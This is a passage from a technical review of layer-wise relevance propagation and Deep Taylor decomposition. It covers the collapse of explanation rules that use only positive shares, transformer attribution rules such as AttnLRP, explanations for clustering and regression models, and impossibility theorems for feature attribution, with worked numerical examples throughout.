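Negative shares can prevent the collapse, but the scores can become huge and largely cancel each other out. If the rows of the matrix are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the difference between them grows from 2 after one layer to 32 after five, so information about the class is preserved. A few negative shares may also be too weak to stop the convergence. Sixt and colleagues found that the αβ-rule still converged with the common setting α = 2 and β = 1, and that on ResNet-50 it converged considerably even with α = 5. Large enough values avoided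 the collapse but produced noisy maps.

The collapse should also be less severe for filters near the output than for pixels, because pixel scores pass through every layer, while the scores of these filters pass through only a few. An engineer who ranks late filters with z⁺ therefore has less reason to worry about it than one who looks for the pixels behind a particular class.

### What a combination of rules restores

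The developers of LRP had noticed the problem in practice. Their 2017 tutorial on interpreting deep networks recommends using few fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept. This fits the theorem, since those layers mix relevance most thoroughly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested a combination of rules that applies LRP-0 or the epsilon rule to these layers. Both rules allow negative shares of relevance where information about the class would otherwise disappear fastest.

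Sixt and Landgraf accept that heatmaps from this combination change with the class, but argue that this only partly fixes the problem. The z⁺ rule still creates a fixed pattern in the convolutional layers, and the relevance from the layers above can only rescale parts of it. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the class controls 64 scaling factors, one for each region of the image. Changing the class can make the region containing the dog brighter than the region containing the cat, but it can't change which details stand out within either. The combination also relies on convolutional networks doing little mixing between distant positions.

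This account fits the combination's clear advantage on PASCAL VOC, where several classes often appear in different parts of an image. A user can tell from a coarse map which object the network responded to. The map is less suitable for deciding whether the network recognised a dog by its fur or its collar if both lie in the same region.

### Which root points are valid?

The collapse shows that one family of rules can fail, but a different rule might still work. Sixt and Landgraf examine the general theory so that their results apply to every rule.

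A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each of them. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point and the input lie in the same region. Across a boundary, the error can be arbitrarily large. Consider a network with one input:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 4 · max(0, x − 1)

At x = 2 the output is 6 and the slope is 5. The output is zero at x = 0, and the slope just above this root is 1. Expanding around the root gives 1 × (2 − 0) = 2 and misses the other 4. Using the slope at the input instead gives 5 × 2 = 10, which is 4 too much. The input's region starts at x = 1, where the output is already 1, so the region contains no root.

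Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to avoid this difficulty by expanding one layer at a time. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the recursion cannot enlarge the region of valid root points. If N_R is the region in which a layer's relevance function has a constant gradient, and N_f is the corresponding region for the rest of the network, then

N_R(a) ⊆ N_f(a)

where a is the input to that layer. Searching layer by layer therefore gives the user no more room than the network itself does.

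Their definition treats the relevance of a whole layer as a single function, which is stricter than necessary when each neuron is expanded separately. In the example above, the first hidden neuron contributes max(0, x) and has a valid root at 0, and the second contributes 4 · max(0, x − 1) and has one at 1. The two expansions give 2 and 4, which add up to the output of 6, even though the root at 0 lies outside the network's region. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that with one hidden layer, any point on a neuron's active side is valid for that neuron. In deeper networks the problem returns, because each neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above, and moving to a distant root can switch neurons in those layers on or off.

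The training-free version never computes its root points and has no step that keeps them in the right region. Requiring biases to be zero or less doesn't solve the problem. This requirement was meant to make the origin a root, but a neuron with a bias of −1 is switched off at the origin, so its slope there is zero and the expansion cannot explain a positive output.

To test the training-free version, Sixt and Landgraf built an untrained network with three layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer, using random weights and non-positive biases. They then explicitly calculated the root points for 1,000 random inputs whose output exceeded 0.1, using the LRP-0, gamma, w² and z⁺ rules. If a root is in the same region as the input, the network must have the same gradient at both points. No rule met this condition for all its roots, and under one rule only 38.70% of roots met it. Under that rule,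 13.85% of roots also produced the same network output as the input, so comparing the two points could not explain why the output was high.

The test can accept an invalid root, because two different regions can have the same gradient. It can also reject a root that is valid for a single neuron, because it compares gradients of the network. Results from a random network also don't show how often trained networks violate the condition. Sixt and Landgraf reply that one counterexample disproves a general guarantee, and they expect larger networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

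### Why the theory permits conflicting scores

Even if every root point is valid, the result depends on whether the roots move when the activations change. Suppose that they are locally constant, meaning that a small change in a layer's input leaves its root where it was. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the relevance of input i is then

Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

By the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of the separate layers gives the gradient of the whole network. If the root is zero and has zero relevance, the formula reduces to gradient×input. The layer-by-layer procedure is then subject to the same noisy gradients it was designed to avoid. Using a constant root within each linear region is a reasonable choice, since searching for only one root per region would save computation.

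If the roots move with the activations, the derivative passed to the next layer changes. For a single connection, the ordinary derivative is multiplied by

1 − ∂ã/∂a

where ã is the root and a is the activation. Since the theory places almost no restriction on ∂ã/∂a, Sixt and Landgraf argue that it can justify any explanation.

A network with two inputs shows how. Let a₁ = max(0, x₁), a₂ = max(0, x₂) and f = a₁ + a₂. At the input (2, 2) the output is 4, and the two inputs contribute equally. For the upper layer, choose the roots

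ã₁ = k₁(a₁ − 2) and ã₂ = k₂(a₂ − 2)

Both roots are zero at the actual activations for any k₁ and k₂, so each hidden neuron receives a relevance of 2. These relevances have slopes of 1 − k₁ and 1 − k₂. Expanding the lower layer around zero, using the slope on the active side, gives the inputs scores of 2(1 − k₁) and 2(1 − k₂).

| k₁, k₂ | Relevance of the hidden neurons | Scores of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
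| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 1, −1 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| −1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| 3, −3 | 2, 2 | −4, 8 |

All four sets of scores add up to 4, so conservation doesn't distinguish the sensible answer from the others. When k₁ and k₂ are not zero, the lower expansion no longer starts from a point of zero relevance. The developers recommend starting from such a point, but the general definition doesn't require it.

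The proof undermines the argument that a rule must be sound because someone has derived it from Deep Taylor decomposition, since a bad rule could have a derivation too. It doesn't show that LRP software gives arbitrary results, because in practice nobody adjusts k₁ and k₂ by hand, and the z⁺ rule always gives the same scores for the same network and input. Deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness result comparable to that for Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a set of four axioms.

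Sixt and Landgraf also consider replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, which has no sharp boundaries between regions. The user could then place the root anywhere, but each expansion would add another order of derivatives, so a network with n layers would need nth-order derivatives, whose behaviour is unknown.

### A good score on CLEVR-XAI

The strongest empirical reply to concerns about the collapse comes from Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Samek, who developed the CLEVR-XAI benchmark. Its images contain simple objects such as cubes and spheres, and a network has to answer questions about them. The benchmark records which objects matter for each question, so researchers can check whether the relevance falls on them. Arras and colleagues found that LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 located these objects particularly well. They suggested that the collapse might dominate only in networks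 with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with the same type of model, a relation network. It answered 93.47% of questions correctly, compared with 93.3% in the original study. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, and with heatmaps for a different question. The maps did not visibly change when the answer changed. When the question changed, the maps highlighted other objects, and about ten times as many pixels differed by nearly the maximum amount as when only the answer changed.

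The relation network's architecture explains how LRP can achieve good benchmark results despite the collapse. The network divides its image features into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of positions and attaches a numerical representation of the question to each pair. Information about the question therefore enters well before the output, and positions that match the question become more active. LRP can pick up these activations even if it has lost all information about the answer.

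An unchanged map can still put the relevance in the right place. If the question asks for the colour of a cube, the evidence for "red" and against "blue" lies in the same cube, so the relevance should stay there. But its sign should change, and a rule with only positive shares cannot show that. Sixt and Landgraf also point out that if an engineer retrained only the final layers for a new task, the explanation would stay the same and could not reveal what the changed model had learned.

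CLEVR-XAI thus provides good evidence that LRP can find the object relevant to a question, but little evidence that the heatmap explains the network's answer, because a heatmap that doesn't depend on the answer can still score highly.

### Recent repairs

Recent work has proposed new rules for convolutional networks, but mostly to solve other problems. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* aims to avoid LRP-0's division by sums close to zero. In a fully connected layer, its rule is

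Rᵢ = Σⱼ (1/M) · wᵢⱼ · xᵢ · Rⱼ

where M is the number of inputs to neuron j. The rule needs no tuning, and it keeps the signs of the weights, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not apply. The paper states that relevance is conserved only up to a multiplicative factor.

Dropping the usual denominator can make the ranking of features depend on how the network distributes its weights between layers, even when the output doesn't. For example, suppose one hidden neuron multiplies x₁ by 10 and the output multiplies the result by 0.1, while x₂ passes through another neuron with weights of 1. At the input (1, 1), each feature contributes 1 to an output of 2. LRP-0 gives both a score of 1, but the new rule gives them 5 and 0.5. If the weights on the first path were both 1, the network would compute the same function for positive inputs, but the new rule would give both features 0.5.

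Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite the network before explaining it. They split a trained ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, g and h, so that f = g − h. The split relies on the identity

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b

where a and b collect the evidence for and against a neuron's activation. If a = 2 and b = 3, an ordinary ReLU outputs zero and discards both values, whereas the split network keeps a value of 3 in each stream. Zimmermann and Loho then apply a version of LRP, called SplitLRP, to the pair. They also introduce SplitCAM, which combines the split network's activations with its gradients.

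Their tests on VGG-16 include the pointing game, which checks whether the highest score lies on the object, and maximum sensitivity, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. The tests also include selectivity and pixel flipping, which test faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring parts of the image first.

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, AUC@20 (higher is better) |
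|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP | 0.871 | 0.282 | 5.168 | 1.473 |
| LRP-gamma, input layer | 0.680 | 0.519 | 3.189 | 1.918 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.836 | 1.012 | 2.727 | 2.404 |
| Random scores | 0.458 | not reported | 3.570 | 1.585 |

SplitLRP locates objects better than LRP-gamma and is more stable, but it does worse than random scores on both tests of faithfulness. Zimmermann and Loho's claim to have improved on the state of the art therefore holds for their methods as a group, with different methods leading on different measures. Stability is also ambiguous evidence, since a map that had lost information about the class would change little too. None of these measures tests whether the explanation changes with the class or with later layers, so they don't show whether SplitLRP avoids the collapse.

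### What the derivation still offers

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead reinterprets the existing maps. It argues that modified backpropagation methods show the input information used in a decision, rather than a score for each input. This could explain why their maps have clear outlines and have helped reveal spurious features. However, this interpretation offers little support for automatic uses, because a program that ranks features or filters needs scores.

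Sarpong and Commey include modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that commonly lead to failures. Deep Taylor decomposition can help expose such choices because the derivation shows when a rule uses only positive shares, and therefore when to expect a collapse.

The theory's deeper problem is that it offers no principled way to choose the root, and Sixt and Landgraf found no way to fix this. For critical applications such as medical decisions, they recommend using several explanation methods, a range of metrics and tests with users. Researchers can still use deep Taylor decomposition to derive and compare propagation rules, but it doesn't prove that the resulting scores are correct.

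## Does the theory help when the model is not an image classifier?

Researchers developed most of the rules described so far for image classifiers built from weighted sums and ReLUs. Other models contain operations that those rules don't cover, so applying LRP to them requires either reusing an old rule unchanged or deriving a new one. Comparing the results shows how much the derivation helps.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A conservation check revealed a serious fault in the rule carried over to transformers, but the more elaborate derived rules outperformed a simple fix on only some models.

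### Why relevance goes missing in a transformer

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector. Its attention heads then mix these vectors:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the vector of token i, yⱼ is the output at position j, and the attention weight pᵢⱼ is the share of token i in that output. The head calculates the weights from the tokens themselves. It gives each pair of tokens a matching score qᵢⱼ, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

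pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖⱼ)

Each token therefore affects the output through both its vector and the weights. Gradient×input, the obvious rule to carry over, counts both effects in full, just as it assigned the whole product x₁x₂ to each factor.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated the error for a whole attention head. If the matching scores and the token vectors both average zero under the attention weights, the relevance of the inputs differs from that of the outputs by

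2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ · ∂f/∂yⱼ

where Covⱼ is the covariance between the matching scores and the vectors. Because the head computes the scores from the vectors, this covariance is unlikely to be zero.

LayerNorm causes a larger error. This operation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε for stability. Under gradient×input, the share of relevance that survives it is

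ε / (ε + Var[x])

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance gets through LayerNorm. Doubling all the activations barely changes LayerNorm's output, so the gradient contains almost no information about their overall size.

### Holding attention and normalisation constant

Ali and colleagues repaired both operations by treating the troublesome part as a constant. In the attention head, they fix the attention weights at their actual values. The head then becomes an ordinary linear layer with weights pᵢⱼ, and LRP-0 applies:

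R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

In LayerNorm they fix the standard deviation, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean. With N activations, and with δᵢⱼ equal to 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N) · R(yⱼ)

A programmer can mark the two quantities as constants in the code and run gradient×input, which gives the same scores without implementing either rule and takes no longer than before.

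Two of the researchers, Montavon and Müller, had helped develop Deep Taylor decomposition, but the team did not derive these rules from root points. They called them "ad-hoc" rules that conserve relevance by design. To test the rules, they started from an empty text, added tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. For molecules and for digits represented as graphs, they added nodes instead.

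| Data | Gradient×input | Constant attention | Constant normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

The combination scored highest on all nine datasets, and most of the gain came from the LayerNorm rule, as the analysis of conservation would suggest. Constant attention contributed more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first. On SST-2, adding it to the LayerNorm rule lowered the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

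On the digits model, the sums of the gradient×input scores were almost anticorrelated with the output, yet the method scored 0.942, against 0.948 for the repaired rules. Conservation can therefore matter very little for ranking features, but anyone who read each score as a share of the prediction would have been badly misled.

### Deriving rules for the whole attention head

An attribution that treats attention weights as constants ignores how the head calculated them, so it cannot explain why the head gave one token more weight than another. To address this, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, used Taylor expansions to derive rules for the operations that Ali and colleagues had held constant.

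For softmax, they expand around the actual matching scores. At a single output position, the rule is

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ Σₖ R(pₖ))

The product of attention weights and token vectors contains two factors, and each receives half of the relevance. With m running over the entries of a vector, the weight's half is

R(pᵢⱼ) = Σₘ pᵢⱼxᵢₘ / (2yⱼₘ + ε) · R(yⱼₘ)

The token vector receives the same terms, but summed over the output positions j. Expanding the division in LayerNorm around zero gives the identity rule, which passes relevance on unchanged.

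| Operation | Reference point | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | The actual input | Gradient×input, with some relevance lost |
| Product of two factors | The actual input, with the remainder split equally | Half of the relevance to each factor |
| Division in LayerNorm | Zero | All relevance passes through |

The table shows that the result depends heavily on the reference point. Expanding LayerNorm around the actual input, as is done for softmax, would bring back the collapse that Ali and colleagues found. Achtibat and colleagues call that expansion "not meaningful" and expand around zero instead, which provides a theoretical derivation for a shortcut already in use. This is close to what Sixt and Landgraf would predict, since the framework can justify either rule and the researchers had to know which result they wanted.

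The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output cannot be attributed to any of them. Suppose two matching scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1. The rule assigns 0.24 to the first score and nothing to the second, and the remaining 0.76 is lost. If both scores rise by 1, the attention weights stay the same but the relevances become 0.36 and −0.12, so a change that has no effect on the model's output can change the explanation.

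Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Flan-T5 and a vision transformer, and the conference version of *AttnLRP* (2024) adds the language model Mixtral 8x7b. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the highlighted tokens overlapped with the correct answer to a question. Integrated gradients scored 0.158, gradient×input 0.386, and a version of Grad-CAM, which weights the last attention map by its gradient, 0.692. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) quotes a score of 0.84 for AttnLRP. The overlap test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because its scores reflect faithfulness only if the model relied on the words of the answer.

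Lee and Millan Arias, who were not involved in developing AttnLRP, also tested its faithfulness on a vision transformer. They covered image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. AttnLRP scored 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and −0.003 for gradient×input. Some of that advantage may come from the gamma rule, which Achtibat and colleagues recommend for the linear layers of vision transformers because attributions in these models are noisy. They use the epsilon rule in language models, where they found no visible noise.

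*Revisiting LRP* argues that LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encodings, the signals that mark each token's position in the text.

### Does the extra derivation pay off?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which ablates one feature at a time. It begins with the rule for products. If relevance is split equally at each multiplication, the scores depend on the order in which a program multiplies the numbers. For example, f = x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). Multiplying the first two numbers first gives them scores of 6 each and the third a score of 12, while multiplying the last two first gives scores of 12, 6 and 6.

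| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. If the derivation treated the product as a single operation, it would give each factor 8, which matches the Shapley value for a zero baseline. The inconsistency appears when the program applies the rule twice, so deriving the rule for each step does not guarantee a correct result for the whole computation.

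You et al. then trained a small attention network without softmax on images of digits and ran it with the matrix products grouped in two ways. The outputs were identical, but the AttnLRP scores from the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 in one version and −0.07 in the other. Integrated gradients gave identical scores in both versions, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance did not make them accurate. Real transformers apply softmax between the products, which prevents the same regrouping.

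To test the softmax rule, AttnLRP was compared with constant attention on BERT, a 2018 language model. The second measure below is the gap in the model's output between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first (larger is better).

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
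| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Constant attention matches leave-one-out far better on the short SST reviews, and the improvement comes mainly from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute this to the softmax rule, which relies on slopes at the current input. When several matching scores are large and similar, removing one token can change the output a lot even though the local slopes hardly differ between them.

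However, the last row of the table weakens the case against AttnLRP. On IMDB, ranking tokens by leave-one-out produces less than half the gap of either LRP rule. A long review may express the same opinion several times, so removing one phrase changes little, and leave-one-out gives every such phrase a low score. Low agreement with leave-one-out is a serious fault if an engineer plans to remove one component at a time, but not necessarily if they plan to remove many. Measured by the removal gap, AttnLRP is slightly better on SST, and constant attention is slightly better on IMDB.

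*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two rules on grammar. For 29,000 natural sentences, it explained why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb, using the difference between the model's scores for the two forms as the target. It then checked whether one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the verb's subject. It also tested the plain size of the gradient and ALTI-Logit, which holds attention and normalisation constant but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers.

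| Model | Constant attention | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient size | Gradient×input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | not tested | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | not tested | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
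| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on Llama 3.2, the newest of the three families. On GPT-2 it does worse than constant attention, and the still simpler ALTI-Logit does best. On BERT base the plain gradient matches AttnLRP. Lapuschkin and Samek, who helped develop AttnLRP, also took part in this comparison, which makes the results unfavourable to AttnLRP more credible. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between architectures with such similar components. A user could not have known from the derivation to prefer AttnLRP on Llama and constant attention on GPT-2.

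The comparison strongly supports the more modest conclusion that carrying over the old rule unchanged was a mistake and that the analysis of conservation had found the cause. Every repaired rule beat gradient×input by a wide margin on all six models, whereas gradient×input did no better than random on GPT-2 small.

### Larger or smaller steps?

You and colleagues suggest computing relevance for a whole attention block at once, so that the grouping of its internal products no longer matters. Users of LRP already do something similar with batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers. It rescales a neuron's weighted sum z with a mean μ and standard deviation σ estimated during training:

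y = g · (z − μ)/σ + h

The scale g and shift h are learned parameters. They are fixed after training, as are μ and σ, so a program can merge the layer into the weighted sum before it. If that sum is z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, the merged neuron has weights gwᵢ/σ and a bias of g(b − μ)/σ + h, and the network computes the same function.

The merger can nevertheless reverse an explanation. Suppose a neuron has inputs (1, 1), weights (1, −3) and no bias, so that z = −2, and normalisation multiplies this by −1 to give an output of 2. Without merging, the z⁺ rule uses the original weights and assigns all the relevance to the first input. Merging changes the weights to (−1, 3), so the rule assigns all the relevance to the second input. The merged result is right, because removing the first input would raise the output to 3.

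You et al. note that earlier studies had found LRP sensitive to batch normalisation and had solved the problem by merging the normalisation into an adjacent layer. LayerNorm can't be merged this way because it recalculates its mean and variance for every input, so it needs its own propagation rule.

Lee and Millan Arias take the opposite approach. Their software, DynamicLRP, assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, so nobody has to write new rules for each architecture. Some of these rules need values that standard software does not store. For example, standard software discards the numbers in an addition because the gradient does not depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones such a step, continues backwards until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes the postponed step. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465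 operations in 15 models, including speech recognisers and Mamba, a language model without attention.

Coverage means only that the software can produce a score. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models. On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP tied with AttnLRP at 1.46, but they had tuned it to imitate AttnLRP, and it skipped the softmax. On VGG-16 it scored 1.77, against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. The gain came from identifying unimportant pixels, since removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the output slightly less than with Zennit. The text and the table captions pair the models with different datasets, so both results need to be replicated.

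Smaller steps also bring back old problems. For an addition a + b, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing the relevance in proportion to |a| and |b|. If a = 3, b = −2 and the sum has a relevance of 1, LRP-0 gives 3 and −2, while their rule gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both conserve relevance, but the second hides that b lowered the output. Rules with only positive shares caused the loss of class information in image classifiers, and transformers contain an addition around every attention and feed-forward block. The paper claims to preserve LRP's theoretical guarantees, but that is little reason to trust the scores.

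### Clusters and anomalies

Some models, such as k-means, have no layers through which to pass relevance. K-means assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre. In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019), Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues rewrite such a model as an equivalent neural network, then apply Deep Taylor decomposition.

For k-means, the quantity to explain is how much closer a point x is to its own centre μ꜀ than to a rival centre μₖ. The squares of x cancel out, which leaves a linear function:

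‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ꜀‖² = 2(μ꜀ − μₖ)·x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ꜀‖²

A linear neuron computes this difference for each competing cluster, and a second layer takes the minimum, which identifies the closest one. The result is zero on the boundary between two clusters, so points on that boundary are natural root points.

Suppose a shop describes a customer by 5 purchases and 2 returns a month. The centre of the customer's own cluster is (6, 2), and the rival centre is (2, 1). The squared distances to them are 1 and 10, a difference of 9 in favour of the customer's own cluster. The neuron's weights are (8, 2), and the midpoint between the centres, (4, 1.5), lies on the boundary. Expanding around this midpoint gives the purchases a score of 8 × (5 − 4) = 8 and the returns a score of 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.

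The theory helps more with clustering than it did with transformers. Attribution needs a quantity to divide among the input features, and a cluster label such as "group 3" isn't one. Rewriting the model provides such a quantity without changing the model's decisions. The expansion is exact as long as the rival cluster stays the same between the root and the customer.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon treat anomaly detection in a similar way in *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018). Their detector gives a data point a high score if it is far from every normal example uⱼ:

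o(x) = −(1/γ) · log Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)

The first layer of the equivalent network computes the squared distances, and the second takes a smooth version of their minimum. The method assigns relevance mainly to the nearest normal examples, then divides it among the features in proportion to their squared differences. If a machine's temperature is 3 units from the nearest normal example and its pressure is 1 unit away, they receive nine tenths and one tenth of the relevance. The useful part of the method is finding the layers, because a squared distance is already a sum over features and dividing it this way would be the obvious choice even without Deep Taylor decomposition.

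### A predicted price needs a reference

For a classifier, an output of zero is often a meaningful reference because the evidence for and against a class is balanced there. A regression model predicts a quantity such as a price or a temperature, for which zero may not interest the user. Simon Letzgus and colleagues, again including Samek, Müller and Montavon, therefore require an explicit reference value in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021). The attribution scores then divide up the difference between the prediction and that value, in the same unit as the prediction.

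A model might price flats, in thousands of euros, at 5 per square metre minus 5 per kilometre from the centre. A 62-square-metre flat 2 kilometres out would then cost 310 − 10 = 300. The average flat on the market is 59 square metres and 3 kilometres out, so it would cost 295 − 15 = 280.

| Question | Area | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes up the price of 300? | +310 | −10 | 300 |
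| Why does the flat cost 20 more than average? | +15 | +5 | 20 |

The score for distance changes sign depending on the comparison. Being two kilometres from the centre lowers the price compared with a flat in the centre, but raises it compared with the average flat. Both answers are correct, but a seller who wants to justify the asking price to a buyer probably needs the second.

Obtaining that answer requires moving the root point as well as subtracting 280 from the model's output. The subtraction alone only adds a bias, and LRP-0 with the bias in its denominator still assigns 310 to area and −10 to distance, leaving −280 with the bias. A reference value of 280 does not determine the root point, because a flat of 58 square metres, 2 kilometres out, also costs 280. Compared with that flat, area accounts for the whole difference of 20. Users therefore need to state which flat they are comparing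 with, as well as its price.

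## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Once the seller has named a reference flat, an attribution correctly divides up the difference in price. But unless the pricing model is linear, the scores may not predict how the price would respond to a small change in the flat. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, 2024) prove that for some questions about a model's behaviour, integrated gradients and SHAP can be no better than random guessing.

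### Completeness and linearity

The theorems concern methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores, like those of integrated gradients, add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. If the user has a whole set of baselines, the average output over the set replaces f(x′). A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

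R(αf + βg) = αR(f) + βR(g)

Both properties sound desirable, and integrated gradients and SHAP have both. Their combined effect is easiest to see in a model that adds up one function per feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Under integrated gradients and SHAP, a part of the model that ignores a feature gives that feature a score of zero. The score of feature i therefore comes from fᵢ alone, and with a single baseline, completeness fixes its value:

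Rᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

This formula uses the value of fᵢ at only two points, so the score stays the same however fᵢ rises or falls elsewhere.

### Two functions with the same score

Take f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| g(x) | 0 | 1 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |

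The slope of g is 3 − 4x, which falls from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input. Integrated gradients averages these slopes and gets 1. There is only one feature, so its SHAP score is g(1) − g(0) = 1. Both methods also give f a score of 1, even though a small increase in x from the input raises f and lowers g.

Suppose a user sees only the score and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with x. Any rule the user follows must treat f and g alike. If the user answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is right for f with probability p and for g with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would with a coin toss.

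Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any complete and linear method can fail in this way if the class of possible models is moderately rich, which roughly means that it contains models that receive the same scores but behave differently near the input. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. They also prove that the sign can be wrong even for simple polynomials.

Gradient×input gives g a score of −1, which has the right sign for a small change. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete, since its score of −1 doesn't match g's output of 1. But the score is accurate only near the input. Someone who used the slope of −1 to predict the effect of reducing x to zero would expect an output of 2 and get 0.

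### Advice and spurious features

Algorithmic recourse means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose model output is at least 1.05, and x measures how much of their existing credit they use. An applicant with x = 1 just misses the threshold. They should increase x to 1.05 if the lender's model is f, but reduce it to between about 0.56 and 0.94 if the model is g. The explanation is +1 in both cases. An applicant would naturally take this to mean that using more credit helps, which is the wrong advice under g.

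The search for spurious features has the same problem. Let x be the brightness of a watermark, with 0 for no watermark, and let the model's output contain the term x − x². At x = 1 the watermark's score is zero, as it would be if the model ignored the watermark. But halving the brightness raises the output by 0.25. An auditor who takes a zero score to mean the model doesn't use the watermark would wrongly clear this model.

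With several features, integrated gradients can also pick up behaviour from elsewhere on the path. Consider

s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 6(x₁ − x₂) · m(1 − m)

where m is the average of x₁ and x₂. At the input (1, 1) the output is 2, and both slopes are 1, so a tiny increase in either feature has the same effect. With a baseline of (0, 0), however, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0. The whole difference comes from the last term, which makes the slopes unequal in the middle of the path and has no effect on them at the input.

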